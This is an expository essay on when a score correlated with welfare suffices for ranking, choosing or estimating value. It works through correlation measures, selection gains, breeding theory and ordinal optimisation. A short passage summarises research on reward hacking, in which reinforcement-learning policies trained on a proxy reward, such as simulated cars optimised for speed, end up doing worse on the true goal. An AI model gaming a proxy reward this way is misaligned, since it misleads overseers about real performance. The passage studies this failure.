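# When a proxy correlated with welfare is good enough for choosing and ranking

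## Welfare, proxies and three uses of a score

A proxy is an observable quantity that stands in for another quantity that is hard or expensive to observe. Schools use test scores as a proxy for education, people use step counts for health, and governments use gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what a country produces in a year, for welfare. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Neth, lists these cases and adds citation counts as a proxy for good research. In each case, people use the proxy to rank options, to pick one, or to judge how much good an option does. Whether the proxy is suitable depends on its relation to the quantity it replaces, which people usually summarize with a correlation coefficient.

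The true value, V, is the welfare an option produces. The proxy score, S, is the number the decision-maker sees. Once both are on the same scale, the error is S − V.

### What true welfare can mean

Philosophers use "well-being" or "welfare" for how well a life goes for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* sorts theories of it into three families. Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is the fulfilment of a person's desires, in some versions only those the person would have if fully informed. Objective-list theorists name goods that make a life better and are not merely pleasure or desire-satisfaction, such as knowledge or friendship.

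Measurement problems strongly influenced which of these accounts of well-being economists adopted. Pleasure and pain are hard to measure because they are inside people's heads, and comparing one person's with another's is harder still. So, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, economists came to treat well-being as the satisfaction of preferences, which can be inferred from choices and measured in money.

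Money-metric well-being is the exact form of that idea. Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, explain it as the lowest income at which a person, facing fixed reference prices, could afford something at least as good, by their own preferences, as what they have. A related measure, equivalent income, can account for goods that have no market price. If someone earns 30,000 a year, has chronic back pain, and would find 24,000 with perfect health exactly as good, their equivalent income is 24,000. They would pay up to 6,000 a year to be rid of the pain.

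Bosmans, Decancq and Ooghe describe the change in money-metric utility as standard practice for evaluating policy reforms. One known weakness is that the figures depend on reference prices, or on a reference state of health, which somebody has to choose on ethical grounds. Blackorby and Donaldson raised a more serious objection in 1988, that a standard rule for adding up social welfare may reject a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one when its inputs are money metrics.

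None of these quantities is easy to measure. Choices reveal preferences, but people choose on bad information, so Adler and Decancq use "laundered" preferences, the ones a person would hold if well informed and consistent. Nobody can observe those directly, and the outcome is often years away when the decision must be made. Decision-makers therefore use a proxy, which can differ from V in several ways. Neth distinguishes a proxy that omits some of the features that matter, a proxy that includes them all but weights them crudely, and a proxy based on a different feature that tends to vary with the one that matters.

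### A fund and its scores

Consider a fund that chooses among projects. Across all the projects that apply, the true values have a mean of 100 welfare points and a standard deviation of 20, so a project drawn at random produces 100 points on average. The fund never sees these values. It sees a score, which might come from a reviewer, a statistical model or a language model. Here are five projects with exactly that mean and spread:

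| Project | True value V | Score S |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 2 |
| B | 90 | 4 |
| C | 100 | 3 |
| D | 110 | 6 |
| E | 130 | 5 |

Pearson's coefficient, written ρ, expresses how closely the pairs of numbers follow a rising straight line. For each project, multiply the distance of S from its mean by the distance of V from its mean; average the products; divide by the two standard deviations:

ρ = E[(S − mean of S) × (V − mean of V)] / (SD of S × SD of V)

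The average product is 22 and the standard deviations are 1.41 and 20, so ρ is 0.78. The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1, and zero means no linear relation.

Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's formula applied to ranks. The projects rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 from the bottom by true value and 1, 3, 2, 5, 4 by score, which gives 0.80. Kendall's coefficient uses only the order within each pair of projects, not the distances between them. The score puts eight of the ten pairs in the right order and two (B with C, D with E) in the wrong order, so the coefficient is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6.

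Changing the scale of the scores affects the three coefficients differently. Raising two to the power of each score turns the column into 4, 16, 8, 64, 32. No project changes rank, so Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients stay the same, but Pearson's falls to 0.60. Adding 50 to every score, or multiplying every score by ten, changes none of the three.

### Ordering, choosing and estimating

The fund can use its scores to publish a ranking of the projects, to choose the top one to finance, or to tell its donors how much welfare their money will buy. These uses require very different things of the scores, and the psychologist S. S. Stevens provided a way to distinguish them. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) classified scales by the changes one can make to their numbers while the scale still serves its purpose, and held that a statistic suits a scale only if it still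 holds after those changes. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) illustrates this with length. Inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so a conclusion about length should not depend on which unit is used.

A ranking stays the same under any increasing transformation of the scores, such as stretching the top of the scale, squashing the bottom or taking logarithms. The hardness scale for minerals, for example, conveys only the order.

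Choosing the single best option requires even less than a full ranking, as long as each option has a certain outcome. The score only has to put the right project on top, and mistakes further down don't matter. But real choices mostly involve risk or bundles of projects, and then the fund has to compare averages. Suppose projects A to E score 10, 20, 80, 90 and 100, which is the correct order, and the fund must choose between C for certain and a gamble with equal chances of B and E. C scores 80 and the gamble averages 60, so the fund would choose C, even though the gamble's true value averages 110 and C's is only 100.

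A positive rescaling plus a shift, S = a + bV with b above zero, does preserve every comparison of averages. If the fund's score were half of V minus 20, the gamble would average 35 and C would get 30, so the fund would correctly choose the gamble. Similarly, Neth notes that a utility function in decision theory is normally unique only up to such a change. Doubling every utility and adding ten, for example, leaves choices among lotteries the same.

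A score used to estimate level must be neither shifted nor rescaled. That same score gives project E 45 points when it really produces 130, so the fund has chosen well but misinformed its donors about how much the project produces. Deciding whether to spend at all also requires an accurate level. If the money would produce 95 points elsewhere, project C is worth financing because it really produces 100, but its score of 30 would lead the fund to reject it. Agreement in level and scale, as well as in order, is called calibration, and no correlation coefficient measures it.

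If V is a utility whose zero and unit are arbitrary, a level of "130 points" also has no meaning until somebody fixes both. Stevens gives the example of temperature, where it is meaningless to call one Centigrade or Fahrenheit reading twice another. Money-metric measures supply a unit and a zero, but they require a contestable choice of reference prices.

Statisticians have disputed Stevens's rules for decades. Velleman and Wilkinson complained in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that designers of statistical software were adopting the typology without answering its classical critics, and Stevens conceded that averaging ordinal data often "leads to fruitful results". That dispute is about which statistics an analyst may compute, and it doesn't affect the arithmetic fact that a nonlinear stretch of a scale can reverse a comparison of means.

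GDP per person ranks countries by welfare more accurately than it measures their levels of welfare. In *Beyond GDP?*, Jones and Klenow (2010) built a fuller measure of welfare from consumption, leisure, life expectancy and inequality. For each country, it is the fraction of American consumption that would leave a person indifferent between a random life in the United States and a random life in that country. Across 13 countries with detailed household surveys, the logarithms of this measure and of GDP per person correlate at 0.98. Of the 78 possible pairs of countries, the two measures rank only Mexico and Russia differently, so Kendall's coefficient is 0.97.

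The levels differ widely, with a median gap of about 35 per cent between the two measures. France has 67 per cent of American GDP per person but 92 per cent of American welfare. Russia has 37 per cent of the GDP and 21 per cent of the welfare, mainly because Russians die younger. Jones and Klenow explain that the correlation is high despite these gaps because the gaps are small relative to the variation in incomes, which is more than 64-fold across the sample. The 0.98 still calls for some caution, because the fuller measure is itself a construction that assumes everybody has the same preferences and leaves out illness, political freedom and the natural environment. Consumption also enters both sides of the comparison, which raises the correlation.

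### What counts as good enough

Whether a score is good enough also depends on what result its user would accept. The weakest standard is that choosing by the score beats some fallback, which may be a random draw or the status quo. These two fallbacks can differ widely in value. Among the five projects, choosing by the score selects D, worth 110, which beats the random average of 100. But a fund that already backs projects worth 115 would lose by switching to D.

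*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) applies the status-quo version to reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns a policy (a rule for behaving) by pursuing a numerical reward. Designers can seldom write down the reward they want, so they supply a proxy. The paper says reward hacking occurs when the policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A trained policy that is mediocre but still better than the base policy does not count as reward hacking.

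A more demanding user wants something close to the best possible. The best of the five projects is worth 130, so choosing by the score gained 10 points over a random draw out of an available 30. That share is the recovery:

recovery = (average V when choosing by S − average V at random) / (average V when choosing by V − average V at random)

The recovery is only one third here, even though the correlation is 0.78, because the score happened to swap the top two projects. The recovery in a single draw of five projects is mostly luck, but over many draws a simple formula relates the expected recovery to ρ.

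A choice can improve on the status quo and still fall far short of the best option, as an example from Neth shows. Somebody cares equally about happiness, x, and beauty, y, so V = x + y. Limited resources mean that 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20, and neither quantity can fall below zero. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Maximising it drives beauty to zero and happiness to about 4.25, which gives V = 4.25, whereas the best feasible state has both at about 3.32 and V = 6.64. Neth calls this shortfall of 2.39 the ideal proxy loss. The actual proxy loss is the shortfall from the starting point. Someone who began with two units of each good (V = 4) gains slightly from maximising the proxy, while someone who began with three of each (V = 6) loses 1.75 units of value.

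The strictest standard is that the proxy must order every option correctly. In reinforcement learning this is too strict to be useful. Laidlaw and colleagues note that when Skalse and co-authors tried to define an "unhackable" proxy in 2022, only rescaled versions of the true reward met the definition. The fund's gamble suggests why. A policy yields a spread of outcomes, so a proxy orders all policies correctly only if it gets every comparison of averages right, and a nonlinear transformation of the true reward gets some of them wrong. The standard is attainable for a list of projects whose outcomes are certain, though it still requires a Kendall coefficient of exactly 1. It is arguably the right standard for a published league table, since every place in the table matters to somebody. A fund with one grant to give has no reason to care whether its score puts the two worst applicants in the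 wrong order.

### Where a correlation holds

A correlation depends on both the score and the population of options, called the reference distribution. Changing the population can change ρ even if the score stays the same. Among the five richest countries in Jones and Klenow's sample (the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Spain), the correlation in logarithms drops from 0.98 to about 0.80. GDP is no worse a measure than before, and it ranks these five perfectly. But their incomes differ by less than a factor of two, while the four European countries still have welfare 20 to 37 per cent above what their incomes suggest, so the errors are larger relative to the remaining differences. Anyone choosing among rich countries needs this lower figure. It is a within-context correlation, meaning the correlation among the options that actually compete in one decision.

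Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy relative to a reference distribution. S must have a positive Pearson correlation with V over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. In their traffic simulation, a few automated cars help to regulate a stream of human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, and average speed is a sensible proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive as they usually do. Under this definition, however, S can diverge from V by any amount in situations that the base policy seldom or never reaches. When training on speed alone led the cars into such situations, the correlation broke down and commutes became longer than under the base policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps the definition and calls the base policy a reference policy.

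*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested whether such failures occur simply because the proxy has almost no correlation with the true reward from the start. It found reward hacking even where the correlation was significantly positive. For each model size, the experimenters computed Pearson's coefficient between proxy and true reward from 30 runs with less than 1 per cent of training complete, and again from 30 runs at the point where the proxy reward peaked. They treated the two as separate measurements because the policy's behaviour determines which situations enter the calculation.

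Likewise, a ρ that the fund computed on last year's applications describes only those applications. If the fund now shortlists projects by some other criterion before applying the score, or if applicants learn to write for the score, the projects it is choosing among form a different population, and the old ρ may be badly wrong for them.

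## Choosing the best option by a correlated score

Suppose the fund finances the highest-scoring project, and its new applicants come from the same population in which it measured ρ. The expected welfare depends on how the average true value changes as the score rises. If that relationship is linear, the expected gain follows from ρ in a few steps.

### From the correlation to the gain

Let z be a project's standardised score, meaning the number of standard deviations by which its score lies above the mean. Take all the projects in the population that share one value of z, average their true values, and do the same for every other value of z. Suppose the averages fall on a line:

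average V at a given z = a + bz

Over the whole population z averages zero, so a must be the population mean, 100. Finding b requires the covariance of z and V, the average product in the formula for ρ. Each true value is a point on the line plus a deviation, and the deviations average zero at every score, so they add nothing to the covariance. What remains is b times the variance of z, and since z has a variance of 1, that is b itself. But by the definition of ρ, the same covariance equals ρ times the standard deviation of V, which is 20. Hence

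average V at a given z = 100 + 20ρz

When ρ = 0.5, projects that score two standard deviations above the mean have an average true value of 120, which is only one standard deviation above the mean.

Now let the fund choose the highest of n scores, and let k be the average z of that highest score. The fund has used no information besides the scores, so the winner's deviation from the line still averages zero, and its expected true value is 100 + 20ρk. A fund that could see the true values would choose the highest of those instead. If the highest true value lies m standard deviations above the mean on average, that fund expects 100 + 20m. Dividing one gain by the other gives

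recovery = ρ × k / m

When the scores and the true values have distributions of the same shape, k equals m and recovery equals ρ.

Both conditions hold if S and V are jointly normal, meaning that a scatter plot of them forms an elliptical cloud. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives the average highest of ten normal draws as 1.539 standard deviations above the mean. With ten projects, choosing with perfect knowledge therefore gains an average of 30.8 points over choosing at random, and choosing by a score with ρ = 0.5 gains 15.4.

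Hubert Brogden, who did personnel research for the US Army, published this result in 1946. In *A New Coefficient*, Brogden (1949) restated it with both conditions and added that, when they are met, the equality holds at any cut-off. An employer who hires one applicant in ten therefore recovers the same share as one who hires half.

An example in Brogden's paper shows why the condition about shape matters. A yes-or-no predictor puts 12 of 51 cases in its upper category. On the criterion, which runs from 1 to 7 and averages 4, those 12 average 4.92, while the best 12 cases average 6.02. Recovery is therefore 0.45, but Pearson's coefficient for the same data is only 0.34. The relation must be linear because the predictor has only two values, so the gap comes entirely from the difference in shape. The upper category lies 1.80 standard deviations above the predictor's mean, while the best 12 cases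 average only 1.35 standard deviations above the criterion's mean.

A difference in shape can also lower recovery. Suppose reviewers spread their scores evenly from 0 to 100, the relation is linear with ρ = 0.5, and the deviations from the line are normally distributed. The highest of M such scores lies, on average, M/(M + 1) of the way up the scale, a formula that *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026) derives for authors who submit only their best manuscripts. The top score therefore averages about 99 with 100 projects, and expanding the pool to 1,000 raises that average by less than one point. The expected gain rises only from 17.0 to 17.3 welfare points, whereas a fund with perfect knowledge would gain far more from the larger pool. Recovery drops from about a third to a little over a quarter, even though ρ is still 0.5.

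### More candidates or a better score

Back in the normal case, the fund can raise its expected gain by improving the score or by attracting more applicants. The average highest of 100 normal draws is 2.508 standard deviations above the mean. For 1,000 draws, the approximation that Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, proposed gives 3.24. Multiplying by 20ρ yields the expected gain over a random choice, in welfare points:

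| Correlation ρ | 10 candidates | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| 0.3 | 9.2 | 15.0 | 19.4 |
| 0.5 | 15.4 | 25.1 | 32.4 |
| 0.7 | 21.5 | 35.1 | 45.4 |
| 0.9 | 27.7 | 45.1 | 58.3 |
| 1.0 | 30.8 | 50.2 | 64.8 |

Choosing from a large pool by a mediocre score can gain more than choosing from a small pool by true value. With ρ = 0.5 and 1,000 candidates, the fund gains 32.4 points, compared with 30.8 from choosing the best of ten by their true values.

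But the gain is proportional to ρ and grows very slowly with the number of projects, at most as fast as the square root of that number's logarithm. Matching the gain from ten projects at ρ = 0.5 takes 118 projects at ρ = 0.3 and a little under 600 at ρ = 0.25. At ρ = 0.1, adding projects is no longer a practical way to make up the difference. The highest of ten billion normal draws is on average only about 6.45 standard deviations above the mean, so even with ten billion projects the fund would gain 12.9 points, less than the 15.4 it gains from ten projects at ρ = 0.5.

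Improving the score often takes less work than it seems. Suppose a reviewer's score is the true value plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 34.6 points, which makes ρ equal to 0.5. If four reviewers with independent errors read each project and the fund averages their scores, the standard deviation of the error halves and ρ rises to 0.76. The expected gain from choosing among ten projects then rises from 15.4 to 23.3 points, using 40 reviews. With one review per project, the fund would need 62 projects, and therefore 62 reviews, to do as well. Averaging would help less if the reviewers shared the same prejudices, because it doesn't reduce errors they have in common.

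Companies face the same trade-off when they rank business proposals by noisy estimates of their value. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) calculates the average true value of the proposals a company would select this way and finds that it generally rises as the noise falls. The value of better measurement to the company is the difference between the averages at the old and new noise levels.

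The case for a better proxy over more candidates is even stronger when successes are rare. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, modelled drug discovery as a search through candidate molecules using laboratory tests that correlate imperfectly with results in patients. They found that a change of 0.1 in the correlation could offset a tenfold, sometimes a hundredfold, change in the number of molecules screened. When the correlation was very low, screening several orders of magnitude more molecules hardly helped. They measured the share of selected molecules that succeed, which is a harsher test than average gain. Judged by average gain, a fund whose ρ fell from 0.5 to 0.4 would need about 700 candidates to match its earlier result with 100.

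Scannell and Bosley offer this as a partial explanation of why research costs per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010 while screening became vastly cheaper. They think the industry ran out of diseases for which it had highly predictive tests. This remains a hypothesis, because companies seldom measure the correlations the model depends on.

All these comparisons assume that extra candidates resemble the first ones. If the fund enlarges its pool by advertising to weaker applicants, the pool's average true value falls and the gains in the table no longer apply.

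### Hiring, breeding and the theory of concomitants

Psychologists who designed hiring tests once judged a test by its forecasting efficiency, 1 − √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between test scores and job performance. This is the proportion by which knowing a person's score reduces the standard deviation of the error in predicting their performance. It is 13 per cent when ρ is 0.5, and only 2 per cent when ρ is 0.2. Taylor and Russell (1939) argued in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests* that this measure had made people needlessly pessimistic. An employer can tolerate large errors about individuals if the people it hires are better as a group.

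Taylor and Russell published tables for predicting what share of new hires will be satisfactory. This share depends on ρ, the share of applicants hired, and the share of present employees who are satisfactory. If half the present employees are satisfactory and the company hires the best 30 per cent of applicants by a test with ρ = 0.5, then 74 per cent of the new hires will be satisfactory. If it hires only the best 10 per cent, 84 per cent will be. A company that hires the top 20 per cent by this test gets a slightly higher share of satisfactory hires than one that has to hire 65 per cent of its applicants with a perfect test.

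The same ρ can look better or worse if we count satisfactory hires instead of averaging performance. In the one-in-ten case, the test raises the satisfactory share from 50 to 84 per cent, which is 68 per cent of the possible improvement. But if only 5 per cent of people would be satisfactory and the company hires the top 5 per cent, the share rises from 5 to 24 per cent, a fifth of the possible improvement. In both cases, the test achieves 50 per cent of the possible improvement in average performance. So Taylor and Russell's tables suit a fund whose projects either succeed or fail, while Brogden's measure suits one that adds up welfare.

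Animal and plant breeders know the formula for the gain as the breeder's equation:

response = i × r × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of breeding values, the genetic merit that parents can pass on. *Resource Allocation for Maximizing Prediction Accuracy and Genetic Gain of Genomic Selection* defines the accuracy r as the correlation between true and estimated breeding values. The intensity i, called k above, is the average standardised score of the selected parents. When breeders keep the top tenth of a large, normally distributed population, i is about 1.755. If the fund selected the same fraction with ρ = 0.5, its gain would be 17.5 points per project financed.

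Textbooks often write the response as h² × i × the standard deviation of the observed trait, where h², the heritability, is the share of variation in the trait due to additive genetic differences. The two versions agree when a breeder selects on the trait itself, because the accuracy is then h and σ is h times the trait's standard deviation. *Strengthening Public Breeding Pipelines by Emphasizing Quantitative Genetics Principles* uses this form to list what a breeder can change. Better trials raise accuracy, more candidates raise intensity, and a shorter breeding cycle delivers the gain sooner. Breeders who care about several traits combine them into an index, and *Expectation and variance of the estimator of the maximized selection response* gives the same product for that case, with r as the correlation between the index and the candidate's overall merit.

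A score is calibrated if it equals the average true value of the projects that receive it. Calibrated scores have a standard deviation of ρσ across projects, and the fund's expected gain is the mean score of the selected projects minus the mean score of all projects. *Genetic parameters and genomic prediction accuracy for piling behaviour* uses this method for laying hens that crowd on top of one another, comparing the estimated breeding values of the 10 per cent least prone to it with those of the whole flock. If the scores are uncalibrated, this method can badly overstate the gain.

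In 1973 the statistician H. A. David began a general theory of such pairings. If one sorts options by S, the V that accompanies the r-th score is its concomitant. Later work by David and Janos Galambos covered the normal case, and *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020), a paper on fast search algorithms, sets out their formulas for its mean and variance. The mean is the one derived above. The variance is

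σ²(1 − ρ²) + σ²ρ² × (variance of the r-th standardised score)

With ten projects and ρ = 0.5, the two variance terms for the top scorer are 300 and about 34, so the gain has an expected value of 15.4 points and a standard deviation of 18.3. The fund therefore finances a project worth less than the population average about one time in five. A fund that makes one large grant a year is much more exposed to this luck than one that makes fifty small ones.

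David, O'Connell and Yang (1977), in *Distribution and Expected Value of the Rank of a Concomitant*, worked out how an option with a given rank by score is likely to rank by true value. In the same example, the top scorer is on average between third and fourth best by true value. In simulations reported in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the top scorer has an even chance of being the best option when ρ is about 0.78 with ten candidates and 0.91 with a hundred. As the pool grows, the top scorer becomes less likely to be the best option, but its expected true value keeps rising. Missing the best option matters little for welfare if the chosen one is nearly as good.

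### When the top score is the best choice available

The fund can be right to choose the top-scoring project even without a linear relationship between score and true value, or a normal distribution. Suppose it sees only the scores, and each project is an independent draw from the population. Then it should expect a project with score s to have the average true value of all projects with that score, because the other projects' scores add no information about this one. The best available choice is therefore the project whose score has the highest average true value. If that average rises with the score, this is the top scorer.

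The fund might gain little from choosing the top score, because the average might rise so slowly that recovery is close to zero. Choosing the top score would still be the best use of the information. Where the average is flat over some range, a higher score within that range brings no expected benefit. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* makes this point about researchers who can submit only a few manuscripts and pick them by a private signal of quality. If the signal is pure noise, the quota reduces the number of submissions without improving their quality.

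A modest ρ may reflect only a badly stretched scale, as when powers of two replaced the five projects' scores. Stretching the scale doesn't change which project scores highest, so the fund can choose just as well as with the straightened scores.

Anyone with information beyond the score should use that information too. *Optimal criteria for selection* extends the statistician William Cochran's 1951 work to breeding programmes that have more information about some candidates than about others. The best index is the expected genetic value given everything known about the candidate. Suppose one reviewer's estimates are so noisy that, on average, only 30 per cent of any departure from 100 is real, while for a second reviewer the figure is 80 per cent. An estimate of 150 from the first reviewer then implies an expected value of 115, and an estimate of 130 from the second implies 124, so the fund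 should choose the second project despite its lower raw score.

If the average true value rises with the score, ρ is positive, but ρ can also be positive when the average true value falls at some scores. Suppose 100 options have scores from 1 to 100, and the true value equals the score for every option except the one scored 100, whose true value is 0. The covariance is 783.75 and both variances are 833.25, so ρ is 0.94, yet choosing the top score selects the worst option. That choice yields 0, while a random choice would average 49.5 and the best option is worth 99, so recovery is −1. The rank coefficients don't reveal the problem either, since Spearman's is also 0.94 and Kendall's is 0.96.

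The same scores work well for other decisions. The ten highest-scoring options include nine excellent ones and one worthless one, and they average 85.5 against a possible 94.5, a recovery of 0.80. Taking the top fifty gives a recovery of 0.96. Brogden recommended calculating recovery at the intended cut-off whenever the relation might not be linear, and doing so here would have exposed the problem.

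Adding candidates now makes the outcome worse, although it helped in every row of the table. If five of the 100 options are drawn at random as candidates, the bad one is usually absent, and choosing by score recovers 0.88 on average. With fifty candidates, the bad option is present half the time and is chosen whenever it is present, so the average result is slightly worse than a random draw. Heavy-tailed errors can have a similar effect without any single bad option.

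A scatter plot would make the problem obvious, with 99 points on a rising line and one in the bottom right-hand corner. A plot of averages by score band can hide it if the bands are too wide. With bands of ten, the average is 85.5 both for scores of 81 to 90 and for scores of 91 to 100, so the line seems to level off. With bands of five, the average falls from 93 for scores of 91 to 95 to 78 for scores of 96 to 100. The bands need to be narrowest at the top, where the fund makes its choice, though real data sets often have few observations there, which makes the averages noisy.

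Calculating ρ among the top scorers alone is a poor substitute for such a plot. In the normal case with an overall ρ of 0.5, the correlation within the top tenth of scores is only about 0.23, much as GDP tracked welfare less closely among the richest countries. *Efficient Discovery of Potent AKR1B10 Inhibitors Using Co-folding Model Boltz‑2* describes this problem in a search for molecules that block an enzyme. The researchers tested only compounds that scored highly on Boltz-2, an AI model that predicts how molecules bind to proteins. Among these, the scores correlated weakly with measured activity, partly because the range of scores was narrow, according to the paper. It concludes that the model is still useful for finding active compounds, but not for ranking them finely.

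The slope of the line is more informative, because a narrower range of scores does not flatten it. For the fund with ρ = 0.5, a score one population standard deviation higher should correspond to 10 more welfare points on average, among the finalists as well as everyone else. If the finalists' true values rise much more slowly than that as their scores increase, or fall, the relationship between score and welfare is different in the range where the fund chooses.

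## Getting the order right

A fund that publishes a ranking, or that must decide between two programmes, needs to know how often its score puts a pair in the right order. This follows from ρ for a single pair, but ρ alone is not enough to determine it for averages over many scores or for choices within separate groups of options.

### The chance that a pair is in the right order

Draw two projects at random from a population in which S and V are jointly normal. The chance that the higher-scoring project is also the better one is

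P(right order) = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

with the arcsine in radians. This comes to 59 per cent when ρ is 0.27, 67 per cent when it is 0.5 and 86 per cent when it is 0.9. A score with no correlation gets 50 per cent, the same as a coin toss.

The formula comes from the geometry of a circle. Let x be the difference between the two true values, divided by its standard deviation. The difference between the two scores, scaled in the same way, has correlation ρ with x, so it equals ρx + √(1 − ρ²)y, where y is an independent standard normal variable. The point (x, y) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The score orders the pair correctly when both differences have the same sign, which happens in two opposite wedges of the plane, each with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(ρ). Dividing the sum of the two angles by 2π gives the formula.

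Kendall's coefficient is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so in the normal case it equals (2/π) arcsin(ρ). *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) traces this relation to Greiner in 1909. Spearman's coefficient has a similar formula, (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2), which appears in *The Bivariate Normal Copula* (2009). A score with a Pearson coefficient of 0.5 therefore has a Spearman coefficient of 0.48 and a Kendall coefficient of 0.33. Anyone comparing two scores should check that their coefficients are the same kind.

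The formula also covers some populations that aren't normal. Increasing transformations preserve order, so S and V only need to be jointly normal after a suitable increasing transformation of each. The ρ in the formula is then the correlation between the transformed variables. *Ordinal Optimisation for the Gaussian Copula Model* (Chin, Rowe and colleagues, 2019) uses this weaker assumption.

Ordering nearly every pair correctly takes a very high correlation, about 0.95 for 90 per cent of pairs and 0.99 for 95 per cent. But the mistakes are mostly between projects of similar value. With ρ = 0.5 and the fund's usual spread of 20 points, the score correctly orders 54 per cent of pairs whose true values differ by 5 points, 66 per cent of those that differ by 20, and 89 per cent of those that differ by 60. Because mistakes between similar projects lose little welfare, choosing between two random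 projects by this score gets the fund half the possible gain in welfare, but only a third of the way from coin-toss accuracy to perfect accuracy. In a published table, these small mistakes may still matter to an applicant who is ranked one place too low.

### Why order is easier to learn than value

In 1992 Ho, Sreenivas and Vakili argued that engineers who simulate complicated systems, such as factories and communication networks, should look for good designs without insisting on accurate estimates of how well each one performs. Their approach, ordinal optimisation, is based on the observation that it is easier to learn the order of designs than their values. *Ordinal Optimization Fundamentals*, a textbook chapter on the method, gives the example of holding a box in each hand. Most people can tell which box is heavier but would struggle to say by how much.

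Suppose the fund wants to compare two programmes whose true averages differ by 5 points. It can score individual participants, but each score has noise with a standard deviation of 40. If it scores n participants in each programme, the difference between the two average scores has a standard error of 40 × √(2/n), which is 2.8 points when n is 400. The true gap is then 1.77 standard errors, so the better programme has the higher average score 96 per cent of the time. The fund still knows very little about the size of the gap, since a typical 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.5 to 10.5 points.

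With 1,600 scores each, the standard error halves to 1.4 points, and the chance of a wrong order falls nearly 200-fold, from 3.9 per cent to 0.02 per cent. Glynn and Juneja (2015), in *Selecting the best system and multi-armed bandits*, describe the general pattern. When the noise has light tails, the chance of selecting the wrong option falls exponentially with the number of observations, n, but the error in an estimated average shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

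The exponential decline can still be slow if the options are close. The number of scores needed grows with the square of the ratio of noise to gap, so if the programmes differed by 1 point, the fund would need 10,000 scores each to be right 96 per cent of the time. The fund also can't know in advance how many scores will be enough. Glynn and Juneja proved that no procedure can guarantee a chosen error rate for all light-tailed distributions with unlimited upside unless it uses, on average, infinitely many observations. If the worse programme had an additional one-in-a-million chance of producing 20 million points, its average would rise by 20 points and it would become the better programme, but 1,600 observations would almost certainly not include that outcome. Guarantees become possible if the fund can put limits on how extreme the outcomes are.

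If one programme's scores are noisier than the other's, the fund should sample that programme more. For two programmes with normal noise, the best split of the sample is proportional to the standard deviations. With standard deviations of 60 and 20 points, a gap of 5 points and 800 scores in total, a 600–200 split gives the right order 96 per cent of the time, and an equal split 94 per cent.

In practice the fund would have to estimate the noise while sampling, which can make its choice less reliable. Li and Wan (2026), in *Large Deviations in Ranking and Selection*, studied procedures that eventually find the best option and whose sampling approaches the ideal split. When the noise is normal and its spread is unknown, the error rate of every such procedure falls more slowly than exponentially as the budget grows, whereas under equal sampling it falls exponentially. Reserving a fixed share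 of the budget for equal sampling restores the exponential decline, and with three or more options the mixture can beat equal sampling alone. These results concern very large budgets, and Li and Wan acknowledge that the adaptive procedures often perform well with ordinary ones.

### What averaging cannot repair

All these calculations assume that the errors have the same average for both programmes. That average needn't be zero, because a shift that affects every option equally leaves the order unchanged, as Lau and Ho (1997) note in *Universal Alignment Probabilities and Subset Selection for Ordinal Optimization*.

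A bias that differs between the options is much more harmful. Suppose the fund scores written reports, and the staff of the worse programme write more polished ones. If this is worth 6 points to them, the expected difference in scores is 5 − 6 = −1, and collecting more reports makes the fund more likely to choose the wrong programme. If it is worth 4 points, the order comes out right in the end but takes far more data. The table gives the chance of the right order:

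| Scores per programme | No differential bias | 4 points towards the worse | 6 points towards the worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81% | 57% | 43% |
| 400 | 96% | 64% | 36% |
| 1,600 | 99.98% | 76% | 24% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 96% | 4% |

The fund can't detect this bias without some information about true values. As it collects more scores, its confidence interval narrows around −1, so the estimate looks more reliable even though its sign is wrong. Before paying for more scores, the fund should ask whether the likely bias between the two programmes is smaller than the gap it hopes to detect. A gap of 30 points is much larger than the bias from the polished reports, so the scores would still rank the programmes correctly.

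### Settling for one of the top few

Ordinal optimisation also relaxes the goal from finding the single best option to making a shortlist, which the user hopes contains at least one very good option. According to Lau and Ho, the option that looks best is often very unlikely to be the true best, but for various problems at least one of the apparent top 50 is almost certain to be in the true top 50, even with large noise.

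Chance alone explains part of this success. If someone picks 48 options out of 1,000 at random, there is a 90 per cent chance that at least one is among the true best 48. With 67 picks and the best 67, the chance is 99 per cent. Lau and Ho liken this to the birthday paradox, in which a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday.

When the shortlist is small, even a moderately good score works much better than blind picking. Chin and colleagues consider 100 options scored with ρ = 0.707, so the noise varies as much as the true values do. If the user keeps the five highest scorers, the chance that at least one belongs to the best 5 per cent of the population is 90.3 per cent. That chance is 23 per cent for five blind picks and a little over half for the top scorer alone.

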